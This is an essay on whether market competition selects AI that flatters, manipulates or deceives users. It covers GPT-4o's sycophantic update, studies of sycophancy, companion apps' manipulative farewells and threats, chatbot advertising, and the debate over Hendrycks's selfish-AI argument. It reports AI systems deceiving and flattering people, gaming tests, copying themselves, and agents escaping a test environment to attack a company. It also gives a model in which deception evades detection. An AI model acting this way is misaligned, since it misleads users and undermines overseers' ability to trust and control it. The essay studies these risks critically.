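OpenAI trains such updates with reinforcement learning, using a score that combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Other changes affected the model's memory and brought in newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

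An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have weight w and quality has weight 1 − w, the candid answer's total is 0.8 − 0.2w and the flattering one's is 0.6 + 0.3w, so training favours the candid answer as long as w is below 0.4. Now suppose w starts at 0 and OpenAI considers three changes that each add 0.15 to it. Each change would pass if tested alone, and so would any two together, but all three raise w to 0.45, and training then favours the flattering answer.

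Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small group of users who tried the new version with those of other users. The small group seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th, it could see that something was wrong with the model's behavior. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

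In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The A/B test probably measured what people liked in the short term. It is less clear that the market corrected the mistake. OpenAI mentions user feedback and its own monitoring but no loss of customers, and four days is too short for many people to cancel a subscription. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to hold back a model over its behaviour even when A/B tests look good, which in effect means overruling users' ratings for their own benefit.

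When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so many users objected that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests. Some of these users may have preferred GPT-4o for reasons unrelated to flattery, and the version they wanted to keep was not the April update. But GPT-4o had been sycophantic before April too, as had its competitors.

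### How people respond to an AI that takes their side

For *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all the writers to be in the wrong. In 51% of cases on average, the models said the writer was not in the wrong. The Decoder notes that even the least sycophantic model affirmed users far more often than people did. A user who switched products to get franker advice would therefore not have gained much.

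Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read an AI's verdict. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. In both, chance decided whether the AI took the participant's side. The table gives the difference that a sycophantic AI made, in points on a seven-point scale:

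| What participants rated | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the AI's answers | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again for such questions | +0.83 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more. They called both AIs objective about equally often, so they apparently didn't notice that the sycophantic one was taking their side. *Science* published the study in March 2026 with a larger sample. Fortune (2026) reports just over 2,400 participants, 1,605 of whom judged imagined disputes.

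The study measured whether participants intended to make amends. It did not check who later apologised or came back to the AI. The comparison also exaggerates the effect of sycophancy alone, because the researchers instructed the non-sycophantic version of GPT-4o to treat the participant's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference between the two versions may come from that condemnation.

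A neutral AI makes a better comparison. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used one that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral AI did. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but this result makes it doubtful that agreement alone has effects as large as those in the table.

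In their main trial, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Compared with the neutral group, users of the sycophantic AI felt better after conversations and found them more helpful. They also became less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70), though they didn't spend less time with them. The researchers attribute the lower satisfaction to users comparing people with the AI, because these users felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives.

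The 0.19-point difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure. Another of their studies is more relevant to what a market selects. In that study, 500 people talked briefly to all three kinds of AI, unlabelled and in random order, and chose the one they most wanted to continue with. A majority, 54.6%, chose the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging AI tended to praise its objectivity. So a company that offered only one style would win the most users with sycophancy, although nearly half the participants preferred another style.

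### Companion apps and the moment of leaving

Some products sell a feeling of companionship. According to *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), 72% of American teenagers have tried an AI companion and 52% use one regularly. Most of these apps earn money from subscriptions, extra features or ads, so they profit when people stay longer.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six of them respond when a user says goodbye. The abstract refers to "1,200 real farewells", but GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four messages with the companion and then sent a goodbye from a prepared list, 200 times per app. Two people classified the replies. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something worth staying for or ignored the goodbye:

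| App | Manipulative replies | Carried ads |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | yes |
| Talkie | 57% | yes |
| Replika | 31% | no |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | no |
| Chai | 13.5% | yes |
| Flourish | 0% | no |

The first five average 37.4%. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and it sold no premium features at the time.

The audit doesn't show that anyone at these companies wrote the replies or asked for them. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and users create many of the characters on such platforms. Clinging characters could become common through selection within the product, without the company deciding that they should, if they hold people's attention longer and the app displays the most-used characters.

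De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies. They were free to leave at any point after that. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an invented company's app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app and to warn others about it:

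| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Would stop using the app | Would warn others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 | 35 |
| Hint of something more to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 | 36 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 | 67 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 | 52 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 | 39 |
| Claim to need the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 | 62 |

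The 14-fold increase in engagement claimed in the abstract roughly matches the increase in the number of messages, but time increased sixfold at most. When the companion hinted that it had one more thing to say, people stayed out of curiosity. In a further experiment, people who got this hint didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than those who got an ordinary farewell. Across the five manipulative replies, three quarters of the people who wrote back repeated that they wanted to leave.

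A rough calculation suggests that market selection for engagement should remove the crude grab and keep the polite hint. The grab added 47 seconds, which is about 5% of a 15-minute conversation. An app gains from this only if it loses less than 5% of its future use as a result, which seems unlikely when so many people say they would quit. The hint added 82 seconds, or 9%, and did not make people more likely to say they would leave, even though they recognised it as manipulative. However, they had read it only once and might feel differently after seeing it many times.

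The gain per conversation is also smaller than the table suggests, because most people leave without saying goodbye. On Flourish, 11.5% of conversations contained a farewell. If Flourish had answered each of those farewells with a hint, the average conversation would have been about 9 seconds longer. In long conversations, where more than half of users say goodbye, the increase would be over 40 seconds.

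*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, September 2026) reports on longer relationships with AI companions. It draws on interviews with 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI when they were about 18 to 25, 13 of whom shared parts of their chats. One woman's companion threatened suicide when she wanted to end the relationship. Another participant said that her companion picked fights and blocked her, and that making up used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more.

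The study had only 16 participants, some of whom the researchers found through their public posts, so it can't measure how common such behaviour is. The companion that threatened suicide was also a user's creation, based on a character with a mental illness. Other participants valued the companions they paid for. One said that his helped his mental health and was well worth $40.

Evidence on long-term harm is mixed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed chatbot users over time and found that sustained companionship use predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. Because the study is a survey, growing unhappiness may also have led people to the chatbots. Chen and Hiniker cite a randomised trial in which companions took time away from human relationships for some groups, but also research in which companions reduced loneliness.

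### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American users on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said it would label the ads, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what the model wrote. The same month, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads.

Ads could work against users in two ways. The more obvious is that the product might recommend whatever its advertisers sell. Nobody appears to have shown this happening in ChatGPT, and a single user could hardly notice it. Outsiders could test for it by putting the same shopping questions to accounts with and without ads. If ads raised the share of answers that recommend an advertiser from 20% to 25%, the difference would equal two standard errors with about 560 questions to each kind of account.

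Advertising can also influence a product's answers without changing its recommendations. A company that sells ads earns more when people stay longer, so it gains from answers that invite another question. In the companion-app audit, the three apps with ads gave manipulative replies to 43% of goodbyes on average, compared with 29% for Replika and Character.ai, which had no ads. But Chai had ads and the lowest rate of the five, so these figures can't show that ads cause the difference. Companies that sell subscriptions also earn more when users stay subscribed for longer.

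### Why an honest rival may not win

In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson explain why a competitor that exposes such practices can fail to win over the people they harm, even when competition is fierce. Their examples include cheap printers that need expensive ink.

Suppose a service costs 20 to provide. Half of its users later incur a charge of 10 that they didn't expect, and the whole charge is profit. The firm earns an average of 5 per user from the charge. Competition forces firms to return this money to users by cutting the visible price to 15. The other half of the users know about the charge and avoid it with some effort, which they would pay up to 2 to be spared.

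A rival now offers the service for 20 with no hidden charge and tells people what the other firms are doing. Its listeners have these options:

| Option | Visible price | Hidden charge | Effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary firm, unaware of the charge | 15 | 10 | 0 | 25 |
| Ordinary firm, aware of the charge | 15 | 0 | 2 | 17 |
| Honest rival | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Users who believe the rival's campaign can save 8 by staying with an ordinary firm and avoiding the charge. The campaign would help them but bring the rival no customers, so the rival has no reason to pay for it. Informed users also have little reason to complain, because unaware users pay for their discount.

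If a share s of users is unaware, the visible price is 20 − 10s and informed users pay 22 − 10s in total. They prefer the honest firm only if that is more than 20, so only if s is below one fifth. To get there from one half, a campaign would have to reach 60% of the unaware users. More generally, the hidden charge survives if

share of unaware users × revenue from each > cost of avoiding the charge

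The harm to unaware users doesn't appear in this condition. They could lose 10 or 1,000 without affecting anyone's choice, because they don't expect the loss, and aware users avoid it.

The participant who paid to make up with her companion is almost a literal case. A user who understands the pattern can skip the paid reconciliation and keep using the free messages. Sycophancy is often easy to avoid as well. Stanford Report's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) describes how Cheng's team made a model more critical by telling it to begin its answer with "wait a minute". A company that advertised a franker chatbot might mainly teach people to type a similar instruction into the chatbot they already use.

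The model fits other cases less well, because it assumes that people want to avoid the charge once they know about it. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author of Cheng's study, says users know that chatbots flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic. Some might choose a flattering chatbot even if they knew. But honesty can be profitable when the charge is hard to avoid. If avoiding it took effort worth more than 5, informed users would choose the honest firm. Users would struggle to correct for ads that secretly influenced a chatbot's recommendations, so a promise to carry no ads may attract customers in a way that a promise of frankness doesn't.

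### What can still correct the harm

Customers who come back every month can punish a product in a way that one-time buyers can't, but they have to notice the problem first, as they did within days with GPT-4o's flattery. After one of the companion experiments, a participant posted a screenshot of the chatbot's reply on Reddit, and others called their own chatbots "clingy" and compared them to abusive former partners. Such bad publicity reaches people who have never used the product.

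Repeat purchase protects users only if those who are harmed stop using the product. *Living with AI Companions* found that companionship use persisted over time, but did not establish whether the people who do worst are the ones who stay. If they are, retention will be highest among the people an app harms most, and a developer who tracks only retention will not detect the harm.

Businesses are better placed than individuals to judge the agents they buy. The manager who pays for a customer-service agent isn't the person it flatters, and can compare how many problems competing products solve. But the buyer's interests may differ from those of the people who talk to the agent. A phone company that judged its agent by how many customers it talked out of cancelling would select for the same tactics that companion apps use on people who want to leave.

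Some users also want an AI that shows restraint. When participants chose between three kinds of AI, 45% preferred the neutral or the challenging one, which is enough customers for a successful product. The companion app Flourish let users leave without pressing them to stay, but this doesn't show that such an app can outcompete the others, because Flourish had no premium features to sell and De Freitas and colleagues don't compare the apps' growth.

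Liability makes the harm expensive for the firm even if no customer leaves. In the hidden-charge example, the firm gives up the charge once it expects to pay more than 10 in damages per unaware user. If only one such user in 1,000 sues successfully, the average award has to exceed 10,000. Character.ai and Chai have both faced legal disputes over their companions. Chen and Hiniker cite an older case from online dating, in which Match Group used notices of fake romantic interest to sell subscriptions. A permanent order from the Federal Trade Commission now restricts the company's deceptive advertising and requires it to make cancelling simpler.

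Courts need a harm that someone can see and trace to the product, as investigators can after a plane crash, and an apology that never happened leaves no such trace. Public opinion may not help much with the subtler tactics either. When De Freitas and colleagues asked whether the company deserved to be sued, people rated the arm-grabbing reply 37 out of 100. They rated the hint, the tactic that held people longest, only 17, the same as an ordinary farewell. U.S. law is also unsettled. Fortune reported in March 2026 that Tennessee, Oregon and other states had passed their own AI laws and that the White House wanted Congress to override such laws.

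### Which tasks users can judge

These correctives depend on when, if ever, a user finds out that the product did a bad job. For some tasks, that happens before the next payment is due:

| Task | What the user can check | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a train or converting a file | The result, at once | A cheaper ticket the agent didn't show |
| Writing code | Whether it runs | Security flaws, and how hard it is to maintain |
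| Preparing a tax return | Whether the authorities accept it | Savings it missed, or errors that surface years later |
| Advice about a quarrel | Whether it felt helpful | How things would have gone with other advice |
| Companionship | Whether it is enjoyable | Its effect on other relationships |

Competition should serve users fairly well in the first row of the table, if they can see the alternatives. The risk grows further down the table, where it is harder to tell good answers from pleasant ones. The risk also varies within a single product, since a chatbot may both debug a user's program and discuss their marriage. A user who trusts the chatbot because the program ran has learned very little about the quality of its marriage advice.

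Companies can measure some effects of their products that individual users can't. In an A/B test, a company could give a franker version of its model to a random half of the users who ask about a quarrel, then ask all of them a month later whether they had made up. No user would know how the other version would have affected them, but comparing the groups would show the average difference. If 50% of one group and 45% of the other had made up, the difference would equal two standard errors with about 800 replies from each group. Many users would ignore the question, and making up isn't always the better outcome. Still, a popular chatbot could collect that many replies quickly, and its developer would then know whether the version users rated higher was also the one that helped them more.

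## The argument that competition favours selfish AI, and its critics

If a developer learns that its best-rated chatbot helps people less than a franker version does, it can choose to sell the franker one. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition will override decisions like this, because developers who make them will lose ground to those who don't. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish and that humanity could lose control of its future to them. Philosophers and biologists have since disputed several steps in his argument, most recently in 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS).

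### Hendrycks's two premises

The argument's premises are that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that natural selection may become a dominant force in the development of AI. If both are true, the agents that spread furthest will be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

"Selfish" here describes behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others. For software, this could be its weights, code or prompts. Hendrycks (2024) describes self-preservation, deception and power-seeking in lecture slides as useful for spreading that information. An agent can be selfish in this sense without wanting anything in the way a person does.

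Hendrycks is also mainly describing selfishness between species. He argues that selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards other species. AIs that were selfish in this way could still cooperate very well with one another.

Hendrycks argues that natural selection will apply to AI by going through Lewontin's three conditions and telling a fictional story. In the story, companies give their agents broad goals, such as designing the next car model, along with limits such as "don't break the law". A less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. That agent does better whenever it can profit from breaking the law unnoticed, so competitors copy it. Meanwhile, overseers who have seen no mistakes for months stop checking, and companies give their agents bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.

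An agent with weaker limits can expect to earn at least as much as a law-abiding one, as long as it judges the odds correctly. Suppose an illegal shortcut earns 50 and carries a 10% risk of a fine of 300. The expected fine is 30, so an agent that is willing to break the law gains 20 on average. If the fine were 600, the expected fine would be 60, so the agent would decline the shortcut and earn as much as a law-abiding one.

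However, this leaves out how customers respond. If they can verify that an agent will never break the law, they may pay more for it or trust it with more work. Once that trust is worth more than 20 for each missed shortcut, the law-abiding agent wins. Warrants had a similar effect in the simulated market of GPT-4o traders, where sellers earned more overall when they could back their claims with a deposit. Hendrycks's step is strongest where customers can't tell the two kinds of agent apart.

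Hendrycks also expects AI to evolve very quickly, because software can change hundreds or thousands of times an hour. But a change counts as a generation only once something has selected among the results. An automated test can make that selection in minutes, whereas customers with monthly subscriptions can cancel only twelve times a year. Very fast evolution is therefore more likely to improve test scores than to improve what customers pay for.

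### Whether the group includes people

Hendrycks considers whether explanations of human altruism, such as kinship, reciprocity, moral reasoning and group selection, could also lead AIs to evolve kindness towards people. Selection between groups can make their members cooperate, but he argues that it produces kindness within a group and hostility to outsiders. How people fare then depends on whether they belong to the group, and they stay in it only while they add value.

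Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, explain why AIs might not keep cooperating with people. AIs don't sleep or get bored, one AI could cooperate with any number of others, and consulting people would slow them down. The three expect AIs to have no more reason to cooperate with us than we have to cooperate with gorillas.

If this is right, the components of an agent product will work well together, but the user will matter less and less. Some evidence fits this prediction. When Zarov and colleagues trained teams of agents on a shared reward, the agents helped each other more but reported problems to outsiders less often, although the shared reward may not have caused the drop in reporting.

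But paying users add value to a product even if they contribute nothing to the work. Suppose a coding agent's maker charges $20 a month and spends $12 serving each user. At first, the user's corrections also save the maker $3 in failed attempts, so the user is worth $11 a month. Later the agent improves, and waiting for the user's approval costs $2 more than it saves. The user is still worth $6, so the maker has no reason to drop them, but it could raise that to $8 by removing the approval step.

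In this example, competition removes the user's role as a supervisor but not as a customer. This fits Hendrycks's account of disappearing oversight, but not the comparison to gorillas, because gorillas are not our customers.

Paying keeps people in the group but doesn't ensure that the group serves them. A companion app, for example, can profit from a subscriber it makes lonelier. People who don't pay lack even the protection that payment gives. Job applicants have no subscription to cancel when an employer's agent rejects them, so Hendrycks's argument applies to them much more directly. It would apply to more people if the main buyers of AI services were other AI agents.

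### More and less Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions but think this shows very little. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In a typical case, copying is accurate but not perfect, small changes usually have small effects, and success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck. Human empires are a marginal case, because some grow faster than others but none clearly reproduces.

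AI development differs from typical natural selection in at least three respects:

| | Typical natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| New variants | Mostly small changes | Can be redesigned from scratch |
| Inheritance | From one or a few parents | Also from competitors |
| Direction of change | No foresight | Designers partly predict the effects |

The second difference means that lineages mix. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection loses much of its effect if developers freely copy each other's improvements. This applies to whole products, where imitation makes competitors more alike.

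Even if selection on products is weak, it could be strong on a tool or prompt that moves easily between them, like a gene that bacteria pass to unrelated neighbours. The critics' argument therefore weakens both the case for selfish products and the hope that competition between products will make components cooperate.

Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important difference. Engineers don't have to try changes at random, because they understand enough to predict some of the results. Nobody in Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market had such foresight, and a developer who saw accuracy collapse there could have stopped charging for tokens. But whoever has foresight uses it for their own goals. A company that can predict which farewell message keeps people in a conversation can use that knowledge for or against them.

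### Domesticated AI

Boudry and Friederich compare AI to domesticated animals. According to an essay published by Human Progress, the key factor is who controls reproduction. Breeders don't let dogs that attack people have puppies, and this severe selection has produced friendly dogs. Breeders can also select for aggression towards other animals, as they did with pit bulls. House cats are only partly domesticated, because many of them choose their own mates.

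By this standard, today's agent products are domesticated, because companies decide which versions to release and customers decide which ones to keep. Under domestication, components should have the traits that their developer wants and can detect, so a subagent that skips its work will survive only if nobody notices or minds. Users should get an obedient product if the people selecting it want one.

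An obedient product can still harm its user. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich that there is no reason why AI should want to enslave or exterminate people. It predicts that AI will instead become submissive and sycophantic, because people select it for usefulness. The danger, it argues, is that chatbots will confirm unhealthy beliefs, and it cites cases of psychosis and suicide. GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 was much closer to this prediction than to Hendrycks's.

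Boudry and Friederich also look at how competition affected other dangerous technologies, including aviation and nuclear energy. Flying became much safer even though airlines and aircraft makers compete fiercely, which is a good counterexample to the idea that a ruthless market must produce harmful products. But airlines can learn from crashes because investigators usually find the cause, so the example applies best to harms that people can see and trace.

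A policy that considers only how a technology could go wrong may also lead to deaths. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry blames excessive caution about nuclear power for tens of thousands of premature deaths from fossil fuel air pollution.

Boudry and Friederich don't claim that domesticated AI is safe, and they concede that AI is more opaque than most engineered products. They also agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs would be a grave danger if they "went feral", meaning that they reproduced without human supervision and competed with one another.

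### Harm without selfishness

Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao reject a different part of the argument. In *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2026), they argue that the danger comes from something other than selfishness, so the absence of selfish drives doesn't reassure them as it does others.

Pilgrim and colleagues point out that the cheap but useless agents in the arithmetic market resemble Hendrycks's selfish AIs, yet a search for bad motives in those agents would have found none.

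If selfishness isn't the source of the danger, checking components for selfish goals won't make a product safe. A component could be entirely cooperative and still carry a harmful trait that spreads because it is correlated with something the market rewards. Users therefore need to know which traits the market rewards and what else changes along with them.

### The exchange in PNAS

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry discuss AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They distinguish between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Tierra, an early experiment in digital evolution, is an example of an ecosystem. Its programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and parasites evolved among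 them.

The three biologists and AI researchers think AI is getting close to an ecosystem scenario, but don't claim it has reached one. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this is still breeding, because people chose the tests. One of those tests was SWE-bench, whose faults show that a breeder's test may not measure what the breeder wants.

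Boudry's essay quotes their objections to his comparison with domestication and answers them one by one. They point out that nobody controls the copying of openly available models, since hobbyists, companies and criminals can all modify them. Boudry answers that dogs and crops also had thousands of independent breeders. He thinks having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that all AIs will evolve towards the same selfish type.

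This works only if the breeders' tastes really do differ. Suppliers who charge by the token, for example, would all push towards longer answers.

Müller and colleagues also expect selection at later stages to undo what developers did at first. A company might train a model to be docile, and a platform might then favour versions that hold people's attention. Boudry accepts that this could do harm, and compares it to tobacco companies making cigarettes addictive. But he insists that the harm comes from people who want profit, and that calling the product selfish adds nothing. His argument settles what to call the problem, but it doesn't change the problem for users of an addictive product.

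They disagree more substantially about intelligence. Farmers breed cows for milk, which doesn't make cows harder to control, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed people without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas a coding agent can run commands and use the internet, so greater ability also gives it more ways around its restrictions.

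Boudry's commentary in PNAS condensed these arguments. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that breeding can also go wrong, because breeders can judge complex AI only by its behaviour. Tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures.

By a standard rule of thumb, if *n* independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A product that passes 10,000 tests could therefore still fail on 3 in 10,000 requests, which is 3,000 failures a day if it handles 10 million requests a day. A developer would need about three million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a million requests. These figures assume that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave differently when tested.

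Boudry grants that developers may be able to judge AI only from the outside, but notes that dog breeders did the same for thousands of years, knowing nothing about genes or how embryos develop. The comparison overlooks how many copies of an AI model are in use. Dogs differ, so whatever provokes one won't provoke them all, but copies of a model share the same weights, so an input that causes one to fail may do the same to millions of others, including copies inside competing products.

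### Whether AI can gain by deceiving people

Boudry writes that in biology, a deceiver gains something for itself or its genes. He argues that a deployed language model gains nothing, because whether it spreads doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. On this view, what looks like deception is the model continuing human stories in its training data. He adds that AI companies retrain models that behave this way, so deception makes a model less likely to spread.

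The first claim is too strong for commercial products. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o partly because test users liked it, so pleasing people helped that version spread. In the bidding experiment by Ying and colleagues, agents won more contracts and made more false claims after revising their instructions. These results could occur without any model having them as a goal.

The second claim has better support, since OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days. Boudry also cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition is improving alignment, as shown by newer models' better scores on alignment tests. But these scores are also proxies, so developers and models can game them.

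Boudry draws a further argument from the engineer Eric Drexler, who observes that an AI system may combine dozens of models that start up for one task and then stop. Drexler argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training methods rather than on whole systems that have to survive. That describes development well, but markets do select among whole systems, since customers buy the finished product. Drexler's observation does show that a product can be under selection without having a lasting self that wants to survive.

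Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives AI leverage over people, whether it came from evolution or training. They cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit request and broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that evolution didn't produce this behaviour, but argue that the behaviour could make an ecosystem scenario possible.

One of Boudry's readers raises a similar objection, citing the OpenAI agents that left a closed test environment in July 2026 and attacked the company Hugging Face. The reader points out that the agents needed no malice to do this, only skill at pursuing a goal. The incident is a good reason to take the loss of control seriously, but it isn't an example of ferality in Boudry's sense, because nothing suggests that the agents went on to reproduce and evolve by themselves.

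Both sides want to ban the release of self-replicating agents. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues want "absolute and complete" human control over AI reproduction, exercised centrally. They warn that imperfect containment of evolving AI would select for AI that evades it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees that feral AI would be hard to eradicate, but he expects a continuing arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

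They disagree more about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues would plan for the worst outcome experts consider possible. Boudry objects that this ignores what people lose when they delay a useful technology, although he notes that even the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle, allows special caution about irreversible catastrophes.

### A formal model of capability and deception

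The economist Tyler Cowen has asked people who predict catastrophe from AI to set out their reasoning as a formal model. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, offers a model for AIs that design their own successors. Each program *m* proposes program *n* as its successor with probability Q*ₙₘ*, and people decide how much computing power f*ₘ* to give to *m*'s descendants. If y*ₙ*(t) is the amount of program *n* in generation t, then

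yₙ(t + 1) = sum over all m of Qₙₘ × fₘ × yₘ(t)

People control f, the fitness of each program, but not Q. The programs form a tree that never returns to an earlier design.

Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. If every program proposes only one successor, and each is worse than the last, fitness falls because people have no alternatives to choose from. Long-run success depends on a lineage's growth over many generations. A lineage whose average fitness alternates between 2 and 0.5 doesn't grow over the long run, because the gains and losses cancel. One with a steady fitness of 1.1 grows nearly sevenfold in 20 generations. A product line that sells well after one release and collapses after the next can therefore lose to one that grows slowly but steadily.

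Harris shows that, under two conditions, fitness approaches the highest level the programs can reach. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" line of descendants identical to itself. A locked line keeps a good design from being lost in later redesigns. Developers can do something similar by keeping an old version available, though suppliers of rented models sometimes withdraw old ones.

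The result about deception comes from asking what fitness measures. If people judge an AI partly by impressions, it can gain resources by being capable or by seeming so:

fitness = capability + deception

Harris concludes that evolution will then select for both. An invented example with four designs, all equally common at first, shows the size of the effect. Each design copies itself faithfully for ten rounds:

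| Design | Capability | Deception | Fitness | Share after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, honest | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2% |
| Weak, deceptive | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 3% |
| Strong, honest | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 13% |
| Strong, deceptive | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 83% |

Strong designs make up more than 96% of the final population, so people have selected successfully for capability. But deceptive designs have also grown from half of the population to 86%, so users get better products that mislead them more.

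The example assumes that capability and deception are independent, meaning that a design can have more of one without having less of the other. If developers instead had a fixed amount of effort, and each unit produced either 1 point of capability or 2 points of deception, selection would favour designs that put all their effort into deception. If a point of deception took more effort than a point of capability, selection would favour honest designs. Dropping the independence assumption can therefore make the outcome better or worse for users.

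The example also assumes that deception simply adds to fitness, with no cost to an AI that gets caught. Suppose people discover a deceptive design with probability q in each round and then give it nothing. Its expected fitness is (1 − q) × (capability + deception), and it does worse than an equally capable honest design if

q > deception / (capability + deception)

This threshold is 0.3/1.8, or about 17%, for the strong designs and 23% for the weak ones. More capable products lose more when their deception is detected, so a lower detection rate is enough to deter it. Boudry describes this situation, in which companies punish deception. But the penalty also favours deceptive designs that are harder for people to detect. A design with a detection rate of 5% would still spread.

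Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tasks instead of human judgment. That would help against flattery, since a calculation is right or wrong whatever the evaluator feels. But systems can still cheat on objectively scored tasks, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests.

Harris also examines how users fare when fitness and usefulness are related but not identical. If the harm an AI can do is limited, usefulness approaches the level that the highest fitness would predict. If it is unlimited, catastrophes can happen even at maximum fitness. This matches the concern of Müller and colleagues about rare failures. A product that provides 1 unit of benefit in each of 9,999 uses out of 10,000 is harmful overall if the remaining use causes more than 9,999 units of harm.

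The model treats each program as a single unit and leaves out communication between AIs, so it does not predict whether components will cooperate. Its fitness formula can still describe how a component gets selected. An orchestrator that chooses tools partly by quality and partly by their descriptions would select for both good tools and persuasive descriptions. The experiments on tool choice suggest a worse result, because the orchestrator often had no information about quality.

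### Thresholds for evolvable products

The distinction between breeding and an ecosystem is hard to use in regulation unless someone can tell which of the two a product belongs to. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing whether an agent system contains a complete evolutionary loop. They list five properties, most of which an ordinary coding agent already has to some degree:

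| Property | Possible example in a coding agent |
|---|---|
| Creates copies or new instances | Starts subagents |
| Passes on prompts, memories, tools or code | Saves notes and skills for later tasks |
| Produces variation | Rewrites those notes and skills |
| Faces selection | Keeps what worked, or loses customers |
| Has access to its surroundings | Runs commands and uses the web |

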